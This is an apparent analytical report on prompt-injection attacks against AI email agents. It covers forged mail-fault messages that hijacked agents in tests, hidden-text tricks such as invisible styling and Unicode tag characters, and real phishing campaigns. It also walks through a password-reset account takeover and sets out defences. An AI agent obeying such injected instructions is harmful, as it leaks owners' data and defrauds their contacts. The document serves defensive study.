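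A bare command conflicts with the user's request, so the attack works only if the model abandons or neglects the user's task. The forged fault instead presents the attacker's action as a step towards completing that task. A model that persists with the task is therefore more likely to carry out the repair. The user also gets the answer she expected, so she has little reason to suspect anything.

Wu and colleagues publish shortened records of agents following this pattern. In each, the model reasons in writing as if the reported fault were real and blocked the user's task. It does what the attacker wanted, then resumes the task. A model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted, so these records illustrate the mechanism but do not prove it.

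The attacker's message contains a forged state, which imitates the codes and phrases that mail systems use to report faults. It also contains an explanation that connects the fault to the action the attacker wants, usually by citing an administrative rule for such cases. A second language model writes both, using reference material on how real mail systems report errors.

The disguise is plausible because real mail systems report some problems by email. The sender of an undeliverable message, for example, usually gets a notice, which a good assistant should take into account. Software can ask the mail service directly about other problems, such as a full mailbox, but the model receives the service's answer and the stranger's claim as text in the same context. When Wu and colleagues tested defences, prompts warning the model about such claims helped much less than software that checked the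 claims with the mail service.

### Attacks on six models

Wu and colleagues tested the attack with four goals on six models, making 20 attempts for each combination, or 480 in all. They divided each set of 20 equally among agents built on four frameworks, including LangChain. The mailboxes contained invented data, and the researchers controlled every account that received mail. They counted an attempt as a success only if it produced a specified visible result, such as the right text in the agent's answer.

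| Attacker's goal | What the agent had to do | Successes out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | Find marked billing records and send them to the attacker | 92 (76.67%) |
| Send phishing | Send a contact a false security notice from the user's account | 81 (67.50%) |
| Deceive the user | Present a false text chosen by the attacker as the latest email | 95 (79.17%) |
| Clutter the mailbox | Create at least ten useless drafts | 85 (70.83%) |

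Altogether 353 attempts succeeded (73.54 per cent). Wu and colleagues suggest that phishing was hardest because it requires an outgoing email, which is more likely to conflict with the model's safety training. This doesn't explain why stealing data, which also requires an outgoing email, succeeded almost as often as deceiving the user. The models may have been more likely to refuse a false security notice than a backup, or the difference may be chance, since it is eleven attempts out of 120.

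On the same goals, older attacks based on fixed templates succeeded in only 4.58 to 8.13 per cent of attempts. The researchers also tried three methods that search automatically for effective wording. GCG alters a short string of tokens step by step, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the message repeatedly. The best of the three succeeded in 33.13 per cent of attempts.

The comparison probably exaggerates the forged fault's large advantage over these methods. The templates did not include AgentDojo's "important message" attack, which had clearly outperformed older wordings in that benchmark and already included an instruction to do the attacker's task first. The researchers used the search methods to tune messages on Vicuna, a much older and weaker open model, then tested them on the six newer models. An attacker who could tune messages on the target model itself might do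 better.

Another experiment suggests that disguise matters. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried several kinds of attack on an agent protected by a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injections. The filter stopped most of AgentDojo's standard attacks but missed many more when the injected text was disguised as harmless, trustworthy metadata. These tests used AgentDojo's workplace chat environment, so the effect isn't confined to email.

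Success rates ranged from 57.50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.00 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. With 80 attempts per model, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large for chance alone to explain.

The overall rate is less certain than 480 attempts would suggest. Wu and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 69.42 to 77.29 per cent, calculated as if every attempt were independent. But they reused messages across the four frameworks, and a message that works on one framework will probably work on the others. They acknowledge that the interval does not allow for this. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts would carry the same information:

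n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m the number of times each message was used, and ρ the correlation between the results for the same message. In the worst case, a message always gives the same result on all four frameworks, so ρ is 1 and the effective sample size falls from 480 to 120. The interval then widens to about 65 to 81 per cent. It would widen further if messages were also reused across models. The attack would still succeed far more often than the templates.

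The age of the models is a bigger limitation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and the 73.54 per cent is not an estimate for those. Good results against older attacks do not prove that a model is safe, either. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which AgentDojo's attacks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, under the default system prompt. However, the researchers saw in the records that the agent often put off financial actions when it lacked details. They therefore ran their experiments with a different system prompt, which told the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. The owner of an unattended email agent might well include a similar instruction, since nobody is there to answer its questions.

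### Which part of the message did the work

Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated all 480 attempts to see how much each one contributed, a method called ablation.

Removing the forged fault from the message cut the attack's success rate from 73.54 to 23.13 per cent. The message still described an administrative procedure but gave much less indication that anything was wrong. Removing the explanation instead cut the rate to 40.42 per cent. Those messages reported a fault without linking it to the attacker's action, and in many cases the model apparently inferred the link.

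| Attacker's goal | Full message | Without the forged fault | Without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 76.67% | 24.17% | 42.50% |
| Send phishing | 67.50% | 18.33% | 35.00% |
| Deceive the user | 79.17% | 34.17% | 54.17% |
| Clutter the mailbox | 70.83% | 15.83% | 30.00% |

The forged fault mattered more than the other component for every goal, as the proposed mechanism predicts. The attack that deceived the user weakened least when either component was removed. Wu and colleagues think models treat producing misleading text as less risky than changing a mailbox or sending mail. This is a concern for agents that only summarise and for flows with fixed steps, where a forged fault may still corrupt the text that the model contributes.

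The ablations show which text the attack needs, but they do not directly show what the model had inferred about the mailbox, because the researchers could observe only its output. A shorter message may also be less persuasive for other reasons, such as looking less like a real notice. Even so, the large drop without the forged fault is hard to explain if the attack works only by giving orders in official-sounding language.

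### Why 127 attempts failed

Wu and colleagues also sorted the 127 failed attempts by what had visibly gone wrong.

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model questioned or ignored the reported fault | 27 |
| The model processed the fault but did not accept the proposed repair | 21 |
| The model refused the action on safety grounds | 16 |
| The agent required confirmation or further authorisation | 12 |
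| The agent completed only part of the attacker's task | 16 |
| The agent used the wrong tool or the wrong details | 9 |
| The result did not meet the test's definition of success | 14 |
| A necessary tool or permission was unavailable | 7 |
| The framework or other software failed | 5 |

The first four rows cover 76 attempts in which the model doubted the message, refused or stopped for approval. These make up 60 per cent of the failures but only 16 per cent of all 480 attempts. The models doubted the message more often than they objected to the requested action, and only 16 attempts ended in a safety refusal.

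In another 25 attempts, the agent started the attacker's task but did not finish it or made a mistake. These count as failures in the test, but they could still do harm. An agent that sends a customer's billing record to a mistyped address has leaked it, even if the attacker never receives it. Including the 353 successes, the agent at least began the attacker's task in 378 attempts, or 79 per cent. A more capable model might have completed some of the 25, just as stronger models in AgentDojo were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

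The 12 cases in which the agent needed confirmation count as failures because the action didn't go ahead during the test. But in practice the request would go to a user, who might see that something was wrong or might approve what looks like routine maintenance.

The seven attempts that failed for lack of a tool or permission would have failed whatever the model decided. Likewise, if the furniture firm removed the agent's unused permission to delete mail, the agent could not delete any, however convincing the forged fault was.

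### The attack on 63 applications

The controlled tests used agents the researchers had built. To see whether finished products were also vulnerable, Wu and colleagues searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish software and models. They found 104 candidate email agents and kept the 63 they could install or reach, connect to a test mailbox and run.

Fifty of these applications had both an official website or similar page and a history of published versions, and only one had neither, so most were more than abandoned demonstrations. The median application had 5,323 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. Stars indicate how visible a project is but don't show how many people have connected it to their mail.

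The researchers first ran all 63 applications with each of the six models on Gmail, for a total of 378 combinations. They then used only GPT-5.2 and tested the compatible applications on ten email services, including Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, for another 492 combinations. They tested only data theft, using invented records that they had planted. For each combination, they counted how many attempts it took to succeed.

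The attack eventually succeeded against every combination of application, model and email service. It took an average of 1.84 attempts across the models and 1.89 across the email services. The email service made little difference, with averages between 1.73 and 2.04, which makes sense because the attack targets the agent and not the service that stores the mail. The model and email service tests add up to 870 combinations, but both include the 63 applications running GPT-5.2 on Gmail, with the same total of 121 attempts, so the number of distinct combinations is probably 807.

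Here the researchers kept trying until an attempt worked, so their 100 per cent success rate is not directly comparable with the 73.54 per cent in the controlled tests. Dividing successes by attempts gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | Controlled test: success at stealing data | Applications: average attempts | Applications: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 1.41 | 71% |
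| Qwen3.5 | 85% | 1.57 | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 85% | 1.63 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 1.92 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 2.11 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 2.40 | 42% |
| All six | 77% | 1.84 | 54% |

On this measure, the finished applications were harder to attack than the researchers' own agents, whichever model they used. About half the attempts on the applications succeeded. The applications' own prompts and controls may have helped, but the figures do not show which of them did.

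The attack's success against all 63 applications still shows that none had an effective barrier to it in the configuration tested. An application that reliably blocked outgoing mail to unknown addresses, for example, would have stopped the attack however often the researchers repeated it. If each attempt has a 54 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts would give a sender a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, although an owner who reads her own mail might notice three strange fault reports.

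The test used Gmail and Outlook mailboxes, but the 63 agents reading them did not include Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, which most office workers are more likely to use. The results therefore cannot show whether the large providers' assistants would resist a forged fault. Large providers can build checks into their mail services and restrict what their assistants may do, while small projects often pass the model's tool calls straight to the mailbox. However, Zenity's attack on its replica of McKinsey's agent succeeded on Microsoft's platform.

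Wu and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of all 63 applications and of the four frameworks. Twenty-two acknowledged it, including those of all four frameworks. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, reference numbers used to catalogue known security flaws. The developers had not fixed those flaws when the revised study came out, so the researchers withheld the numbers to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable products.

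## Hidden text, and what has been found in real mail

A sender can include text that the owner's mail program never displays but that an email agent passes to its model. If a strange fault report is hidden this way, an owner who reads her own mail sees an ordinary message and can't notice the report.

This works because the mail program and the agent's software process a message differently. The mail program displays it according to the sender's layout, while the agent's software extracts the text and puts it in a prompt, usually without rendering the message. Whether hidden text reaches the prompt therefore depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email, as Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*.

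### Invisible styling, second copies and old threads

Most business email uses HTML, the language of web pages, which lets the sender set the size and colour of every passage. Text with a font size of zero, or white text on a white background, is invisible on screen but remains in the message's code. Software that simply deletes the HTML tags keeps the hidden words but removes the only evidence that they were hidden.

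Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested the effect of hidden text on email summaries in August 2026 for the security company Forcepoint. He built an Outlook add-in that sent each email's headers and body to Claude Haiku 4.5 for a summary. He tested two versions of an email about an invoice. In one, the model received 472 hidden characters in addition to the 537 that the recipient could see. All ten summaries of that version gave a false date and a false amount of 46,200 euros, more than five times the real one. They also left out the real deadline and didn't mention any contradiction. All ten summaries of the clean version were correct on these points.

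The test used one message, one model and no safeguards, a setup Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. He also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so the ten runs are closer to one trial repeated than to ten separate trials. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports Gibney as saying that the test proves the attack works reliably in production, but the test is too limited to show that.

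Gibney's test is better evidence about the mail system. Outlook's editor strips the styling that hides text when a user pastes the text in, but Outlook kept that styling when Gibney sent the message from a program and when the message arrived. An owner therefore can't count on her mail service to remove hidden text. In 2025 a researcher used similar white, zero-size text to put a false warning into Gemini's email summaries (IT Brew, 2025).

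A message can also contain two versions of its body. MIME, the standard for structuring email, lets the sender include a plain-text version for programs that cannot display HTML. The two versions should match, but the standard does not enforce this. Mail programs normally show the HTML version, while an agent's developer may prefer the plain text because it needs less cleaning, so the owner and the model could be reading different messages.

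*promptbait* (2025) describes a phishing email to a Gmail user that exploited this gap. The visible version was a notice about an expiring password. The plain-text version contained a prompt that seemed designed to draw an AI-based filter into long reasoning instead of labelling the message as phishing. However, TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, apparently about the same campaign, quotes the researcher as unable to confirm that this was the attacker's intent. The text might instead have been meaningless filler or a false flag.

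A sender can hide text in an email's quoted history without any special code. Replies usually include the earlier messages below the new one, and mail programs often collapse them. The sender can write anything there, including replies that nobody sent. He can also push text off the screen with a few dozen blank lines. Few people will scroll down to it, but the model receives all of it.

Any attachment the agent opens can also contain hidden text. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports an example from the security company Barracuda in which a job applicant's résumé contained a hidden request for an AI screening tool to give a score of ten out of ten. A supplier's PDF invoice to the furniture firm could also contain hidden text.

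### Characters that the screen leaves out

Some characters are invisible whatever their size or colour. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a block of 128 "tag" characters, originally intended for marking the language of a text and now largely obsolete. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that the block contains a shadow copy of the printable characters in ASCII, the older standard that covers the English alphabet, digits and common punctuation. In hexadecimal, the base-16 notation used for Unicode numbers,

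tag character = ASCII character + E0000

The letter A has the number 41, and its invisible counterpart, called a tag character, has the number E0041. Anyone can convert an English sentence into tag characters by adding E0000 to each character's number, and software can recover the sentence by subtracting it. Most fonts and mail programs draw nothing for tag characters, so a paragraph can sit between two visible words without leaving a gap.

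The security researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated prompt injection with tag characters, now called ASCII smuggling, in January 2024, according to Robust Intelligence (2024). Deleting the HTML does not stop this attack, because tag characters are part of the text itself and also survive in a plain-text message.

Tag characters still have a few legitimate uses. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, for example, each consist of a black flag, tag characters that spell a code ("gbwls" for Wales), and a final tag character to mark the end. Invisible characters also have malicious uses unrelated to language models. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists them as a way to hide malicious code from people and simple scanners. Tag characters in an email therefore do not prove that somebody was trying to reach an AI.

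### Messages written for mail filters

Most of the hidden text that security companies have reported in real mail was probably aimed at the filters that check messages for fraud before delivery, not at email agents. These filters increasingly use language models or other machine learning. They still matter to an agent's owner, because a message that gets past the filter reaches the mailbox where the agent works.

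SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a sample that the security company StrongestLayer analysed. The email, sent on 6 September 2025, posed as a Booking.com invoice. A hidden part of the page contained irrelevant comments in several languages, an instruction to classify the message as harmless, and a ready-made assessment that rated the risk as low. The attached HTML file exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. If the exploit worked, it downloaded another file containing more hidden text for AI scanners.

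StrongestLayer's co-founder told SC Media that security tools are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as general chatbots, although they are often specially trained and clean their input more thoroughly. The report does not identify any scanner that accepted the false assessment.

The email security company Sublime Security has found that attackers more commonly hide harmless text in their messages. In a post from May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott describe a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size type. A fake health-insurance announcement contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither hidden text included an instruction. The attackers apparently hoped that enough harmless text would make a filter treat the whole message as harmless.

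Bertiger and Wescott call this prompt injection, although spammers padded their messages with innocent words to confuse statistical filters long before language models existed. They say such padding could change a verdict if the other signs of fraud were weak. Sublime's own filter caught both messages.

A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, described a more elaborate example that Sublime had found. A phishing email contained a fake link to a shared document, followed by a long blank space. Below the space, the attacker had placed text that imitated technical data about open browser tabs, and then an unrelated customer-service thread. Part of the imitation was in the first person, as if the AI reading it were describing its own policy. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a security scanner to adopt these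 words as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link.

The attacker could instead have used a browser's AI assistant to write the email and pasted in some of the assistant's background text by mistake. Sublime also flagged these messages, and Scholten and Filar give no example of one that fooled a scanner.

The posts from Sublime, a filter company, describe only attacks that its filter caught. A message that got past the filter would probably not have appeared there, so the posts show little about how many attacks were missed.

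### Messages written for assistants

In May, Bertiger and Wescott still considered attacks on agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept", and expected few real ones until such agents became common. Two reports in October 2026 described attempts in real mail.

Barracuda published the first on 7 October. Mascellino reports that the message looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and had a good spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on reputation. The attacker had attached a password-protected file and put the password in the message, so the recipient could open the file but a filter that did not try the password could not inspect its contents. The message also contained hidden instructions that could make the recipient's assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had sensibly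 ignored the email might then come back to it.

In another of Barracuda's examples, the attacker hid instructions in an invoice email so that the assistant's summary would include a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports an assistant that followed the instructions.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) details the second case, which Sublime observed on 22 October. The fraudsters sent invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company, mostly to financial controllers. They posed as founders or chief executives of the controllers' own firms, made up earlier replies, and offered a 10 per cent discount that would soon expire.

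The messages also contained a short instruction written in tag characters, inside a passage that the sender had hidden further by making it tiny, white and zero-sized. The instruction was to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address in the target's domain whose name suggested the accounts payable department. An agent that complied would have sent a false invoice to the people who pay invoices, and it would have appeared to come from a colleague's mailbox. A rule that only stopped mail from leaving the company would not have prevented this.

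At the furniture firm, the hidden instruction would have been almost unnecessary, because the owner's rule already forwards invoices to accounts. It would matter more at a firm whose agent can forward mail but has no such rule.

Sublime tested the hidden text on several models. Trent reports that some never mentioned it, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged it as an injection and advised reporting the message. These differences could come from the models or from how the surrounding software handles invisible characters. Trent does not mention any agent forwarding the invoice, either in these tests or at a targeted company. The campaign shows that criminals have tried to instruct email agents, but not that any agent has followed the instructions.

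### Millions of matches and no instructions

Microsoft's researchers searched for such orders on a much larger scale. Their search rule flagged any message containing tag characters in mail passing through Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security service. According to Microsoft, the first version kept matching legitimate messages that contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji. After the researchers excluded these, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding examples.

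The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high until mid-May, except on weekends, when there were almost none. About 96 per cent of the matches came from a campaign of fake business-loan offers, sent from hundreds of disposable domains through a legitimate marketing service.

The researchers found no hidden instructions in the sample of messages they examined. Invisible characters are known as a way to show models text that people can't see, but the loan fraudsters who sent these messages used them to hide words from filters. They put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so a person still saw the whole word, but a filter looking for those seven letters in a row would not find them. The character could also disrupt a machine-learning filter, because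 it changes how the software splits the word into tokens.

The tag characters didn't help the senders much against Microsoft, which says it flagged over 99 per cent of the messages using checks that didn't depend on those characters, such as the reputation of the sender and the links.

A company that counted every match as prompt injection could have announced more than a million attacks on AI assistants in a day. To get from hidden text to actual hijacks, one would need several more figures:

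hijacks = *H* × *i* × *r* × *o*

*H* is the number of messages with hidden text, *i* the share of these that contain an instruction for an agent, *r* the share of those instructions that reach an agent's model, and *o* the share that the agent then carries out. Microsoft measured *H* for one kind of hidden text, and its sample suggests that *i* was close to zero in this campaign, though it can't rule out a few instructions among so many messages. None of the reports on real campaigns gives *r* or *o*.

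The count also depends on definitions. Greshake and colleagues call any injection that arrives by email "indirect". Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for attacks meant to make an agent act and "indirect" for attacks meant to mislead a filter. Sublime's figure for "indirect" attacks would therefore mostly cover messages like the one with the romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott say the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines accounts for less than 1 per cent of what Sublime sees.

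Nearly all these observers sell email security, so they benefit if customers worry about hidden prompts. That Sublime page is an advertisement for the company's product, and Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) includes a pitch for its email protection suite. But these companies also have access to the mail, and few others could have found these cases. Their least alarming findings deserve the most trust, because Sublime had little to gain from calling the dramatic attacks rare, and Microsoft had little to gain from reporting that its search for hidden instructions had turned up loan spam.

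ReversingLabs quotes a similar judgement from Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at OWASP, a software security non-profit. Wilson saw signs that attackers were experimenting and that criminals were discussing and selling tools for such attacks, but no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email.

### Giving the model only what a person can see

The direct remedy is to clean the message before the model reads it. Gibney recommends extracting the text that the mail program shows the user and passing only that to the model. Microsoft's principle for filters is "normalize before you match", which means converting text to a standard form without invisible characters before the filter checks it. Microsoft advises doing the same before an AI assistant takes in email.

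Wilson explains that hidden text is easier to find than injections, because software only has to compare what the sender included with what the recipient can see, rather than judge what a sentence is meant to do. The owner also loses little if the software removes hidden text, because a summary of an email should rarely depend on words she could not have read in it.

| Where the text is | How software can remove it | What makes this difficult |
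|---|---|---|
| Invisible styling | Work out what the mail program would display and drop the rest | Text in almost the background colour |
| HTML comments | Delete them | Very little |
| Plain-text version | Use the version that the owner sees | Different mail programs may show different versions |
| Tag and zero-width characters | Delete them once the message is decoded | A few emojis and languages need some of them |
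| Attachments | Clean the text of each file in the same way | Every file format has its own ways to hide text |

HTML can represent any character by a numeric code, so software that looks for tag characters before decoding the HTML may miss them.

The passage from the romance novel shows why a check for white text on white would not be enough. Web designers measure how readable a colour is against its background with the ratio

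contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Identical colours give a contrast of 1, and accessibility guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for ordinary text. The colours in Sublime's sample give about 1.03. A person would see an empty area, but a program that removed only exact matches would keep the text. The developer has to choose a minimum contrast, and one set too high would also remove the pale small print in genuine newsletters.

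Another way is to render the message as an image and read the words with optical character recognition, which Microsoft's filter can do. This handles most kinds of styling that hide text at once, but it takes more computing and may misread a digit in an account number.

The flag emojis are a bigger problem for counting attacks than for cleaning text. A detector that doesn't account for them will raise false alarms, as Microsoft's did. A cleaner that deletes every tag character only turns the Welsh flag into a plain black one, which is acceptable for the furniture firm's agent. A developer who wants to keep the flags should allow only the three exact sequences. If the software accepted any tag characters after a black flag, an attacker could put a black flag in front of his hidden paragraph. Zero-width characters need more care, because some of them join the parts of multi-part emojis, and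 Persian spelling uses one inside words.

Hidden text can be harmless. Many newsletters, for example, contain a hidden line that mail programs show as a preview in the inbox. The agent's software can delete hidden text without blocking the message, and warn only when the amount is large or unusual.

Arntz quotes the software developer Apollo Raines, who thinks every vendor should strip hidden content but calls it "an arms race", because each new way to encode text creates a new vulnerability. Giving the assistant only the text that the mail program displays, instead of filtering out a list of known tricks, reduces this problem but does not help against malicious instructions that the sender leaves visible.

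Forcepoint tested that case in September 2026. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes six test emails in which the researchers left the added content in plain view, put it below 30 blank lines or hid it with styling. They found that forged content in an email thread could change a summary without hidden text or anything that looked like a command. Cleaning cannot remove a forged reply in plain view, because it is made of the same visible characters as a real one. The forged fault reports that deceived Wu and colleagues' agents would also survive cleaning, since they work as ordinary readable text.

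To detect a forged thread, the firm's software could search the owner's sent mail for each reply attributed to her. If a reply isn't there, the agent should not rely on the quotation. This check would expose an invented approval from the owner, but not an invented exchange between two outsiders. It also wouldn't help with the bill for teak oil, which contains no false history and nothing hidden.

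## Forwarding and replying: what can leave the mailbox

When an agent acts on text from a stranger's email, the harm depends on what the agent can send and to whom. The owner decides much of this when she words a rule. "Forward complaints to whoever should handle them" looks as ordinary as "forward invoices to accounts", but it lets a stranger influence where the firm's mail goes because it doesn't name a recipient.

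### Four ways to word a forwarding rule

| The owner's rule | Who receives the mail | What the agent sends | What the sender can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward invoices to accounts" | Accounts | The incoming message | Whether the agent forwards it and what accounts reads |
| "Forward invoices to accounts with any useful background" | Accounts | The message and related material | The same, plus the choice of material |
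| "Forward complaints to whoever should handle them" | Anyone the model picks | The message, perhaps with background | The same, plus the recipient |
| "Do what the message asks" | Anyone | Anything the agent can open | The same, plus the action itself |

If the agent forwards only the incoming message to a fixed address, it can't reveal any of the firm's secrets, because the sender already knows what they wrote. A fake bill can still reach the accounts department this way. The protection holds only if ordinary software, rather than the language model, fills in the address and attaches the original message.

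Suppose the accounts department keeps asking what invoices are for, so the owner tells the agent to add useful background when forwarding them. The agent now searches the mailbox, and the sender's wording guides the search. A fake invoice that mentions a settlement with a former employee could lead the agent to attach the owner's letters to her solicitor, which the accounts clerk was never meant to see. If the clerk then writes to the sender to query the invoice and leaves the agent's note quoted below, the letters also leave the firm. If the firm used an outside bookkeeper, forwarding the invoice would itself send the letters outside the firm.

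When the model picks the recipient, a stranger can suggest one in an email. For example, a complaint might say that an outside company now handles the firm's customer care, and give an address the stranger controls. Forwarding only the complaint would return the stranger's own words, but an agent trying to be helpful might also attach the customer's order history, which the stranger would then receive.

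An owner going on holiday might tell the agent to do what each message asks. The agent would then move a customer's delivery to Friday on request, but it would also send last month's orders to a stranger who asked for them. Defences against prompt injection often check whether an action fits the user's instructions, and sending the orders would pass that check because the owner told the agent to comply. It would be safer for the owner to list the requests the agent may grant, such as changing a delivery date or resending a customer's own invoice.

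Replies need to be considered separately because anything the firm's agent adds to a delivery answer goes to the sender, who may be attacking it. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical case much like Zenity's attack. A finance agent replies to confirm each invoice it receives. Its maker told it to handle only invoices and basic finance questions, but hidden instructions in a stranger's email lead it to search its knowledge files and email the results to the stranger.

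Microsoft uses the example to present a security product that inspects each planned step and blocks the search. The furniture firm could also limit what a reply can contain by having ordinary software look up one order and insert its delivery date into a fixed sentence. The reply then could not include the rest of the order sheet.

### Finding agents that let the model fill in every field

In Copilot Studio, where Zenity attacked its replica of McKinsey's agent, the person building an agent can let the model fill in every field of an outgoing email. Microsoft offers administrators ready-made "hunting queries", which security staff use to look for problems before an alarm goes off. One, called "Sending email to AI-controlled input values", finds such agents, and another finds agents that send to external mailboxes.

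The query selects agents, excluding deleted ones, that plan their own steps and have an Outlook send action with no preset inputs. According to the accompanying guidance, administrators should ask the agent's owner whether the business needs this arrangement and should set a fixed recipient where possible.

A match doesn't prove that a stranger can exploit the agent, which may start only on its owner's request and read nothing from outside. The query also appears to miss some risky agents, because it looks only for actions with no preset inputs. If a maker presets just the subject line, the agent no longer matches, although the model still chooses the recipient. An administrator who wants to prevent leaks should therefore check the recipient field separately.

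### Other people's letters and the firm's passwords

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden attacks on agents, breaks a data leak down into five conditions:

leak requires *S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*

*S* is access to a secret, *T* is an event that triggers the malicious behaviour, *A* is the authority to act, *E* is a permitted way to send data out, and *R* is an attacker who can receive and read the result. The symbol ∧ means "and", so removing any one condition prevents the leak.

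An email agent can easily meet all five. The mailbox contains the secrets, receives the attacker's message and can send the secrets out, and the attacker needs only an inbox of his own. Of the 63 applications that Wu and colleagues attacked, 57 could find a message, copy it and send it without asking the user to confirm each step. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations.

Some messages are worth more than their contents, because they give access to other accounts. Wu and colleagues call email the "root of trust for digital identity", since many services use it to check who someone is. Suppose an attacker wants to take over the furniture firm's web shop:

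1. He enters the firm's address on the shop's login page and says he has forgotten the password.
2. The company hosting the shop emails a reset link to the firm.
3. He sends the firm an email that gets the agent to find the newest message from that company and send it to him.
4. He opens the link and sets a new password.

He now controls the shop, though he never had the firm's email password. If the agent can delete mail, he can also have it delete the password-change notice.

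Login codes often expire within minutes, and reset links may last only a little longer. An agent that runs as soon as mail arrives is therefore much more useful for this attack than one that starts at eight in the morning. The attacker also chooses when to request the link and can request a new one for each attempt.

The available tests give little idea how often this would work. In AgentDojo, attackers rarely got a model to email a security code. Forged fault reports were much more successful, but they asked for billing records, and a model might be less likely to forward a password reset than an old bill.

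The agent's software can keep reset links and login codes away from the model, which seldom needs them to sort or answer mail. MITRE's *Email Collection* (2020), an entry in its catalogue of attackers' methods, recommends confirming password resets and payments through a channel other than email. If a web shop also requires a code from an app on the owner's phone, an attacker can't reset the password with a stolen link alone. A code sent to the same mailbox would add little protection, because the agent could forward that too.

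### Writing as the firm, and writing to a colleague

A hijacked agent can also attack the people its user knows. In the phishing attack that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent searches the mailbox for frequent correspondents, then sends them messages the attacker wrote. A customer of the furniture firm might get a request to pay the balance on her bench into a new account. The request comes from the firm's real address, so it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the agent can add it to her genuine email thread with the firm.

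Another company's sender allowlist would not help either. If the timber supplier's agent accepts orders from the furniture firm's address, it will also accept an order that the firm's hijacked agent sends from that address. For the supplier, this is the same as a criminal logging in to the firm's account, but without a stolen password.

Messages can gain trust inside a company in the same way. Suppose the accounts department has its own agent, which can prepare payments and accepts mail only from the firm's own addresses. A fraudster can't write to it directly, so he sends the firm's public address an invoice containing instructions for the accounts agent. The agent that reads the public address correctly recognises an invoice and forwards it. The accounts agent then receives a message from a colleague's address that passes every sender check but contains the fraudster's instructions. He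 has reached an agent that can prepare payments, even though the one that forwarded his invoice might not be able to.

In October 2026, Sublime observed fake invoices that contained a hidden request for a similar internal forward. Microsoft's setting that keeps outside mail away from Copilot might not stop such a message after an internal forward, because the sender's domain is then the company's own.

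The forwarding software should therefore record that the text came from outside and pass that record on with the message, so that the accounts agent's software can treat the invoice as a stranger's, whoever forwarded it. Asking the first model to mention the origin in its covering note would be a weaker safeguard, because the fraudster's text could cause the model to leave the origin out.

### A forwarding rule that stays behind

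An agent that can create forwarding rules in the mailbox settings can do more lasting damage than one that has to send each stolen message itself. Unlike the owner's instructions to the agent, these rules run on the mail server without a language model. One successful injection could set the server to copy every future message to the attacker, and the rule would stay in place even if the owner replaced the model or disconnected the agent.

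Criminals who break into mailboxes have long used forwarding rules. MITRE notes that these rules can preserve an attacker's access after an administrator resets a stolen password. It lists five groups that have abused forwarding or redirection. LAPSUS$, for example, set an organisation-wide rule that sent all incoming and outgoing mail to an account it had just created. Scattered Spider redirected messages that would have warned users of suspicious activity on their accounts.

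These groups needed access to an account before they could set a rule. A stranger might get an email agent to set one by sending a message, if the agent has permission to change mailbox settings. The five operations that Wu and colleagues studied do not include setting rules. Gmail and Outlook require programs to get separate permissions for changing settings and sending mail, so an owner can easily withhold the first.

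That separation doesn't protect an agent that works through a web browser where the user is already logged in. OpenAI warns that an agent in its Atlas browser can do many of the things its user can do there, and that an injection could lead it to forward a sensitive email or send money. Such an agent can also open the mailbox settings page.

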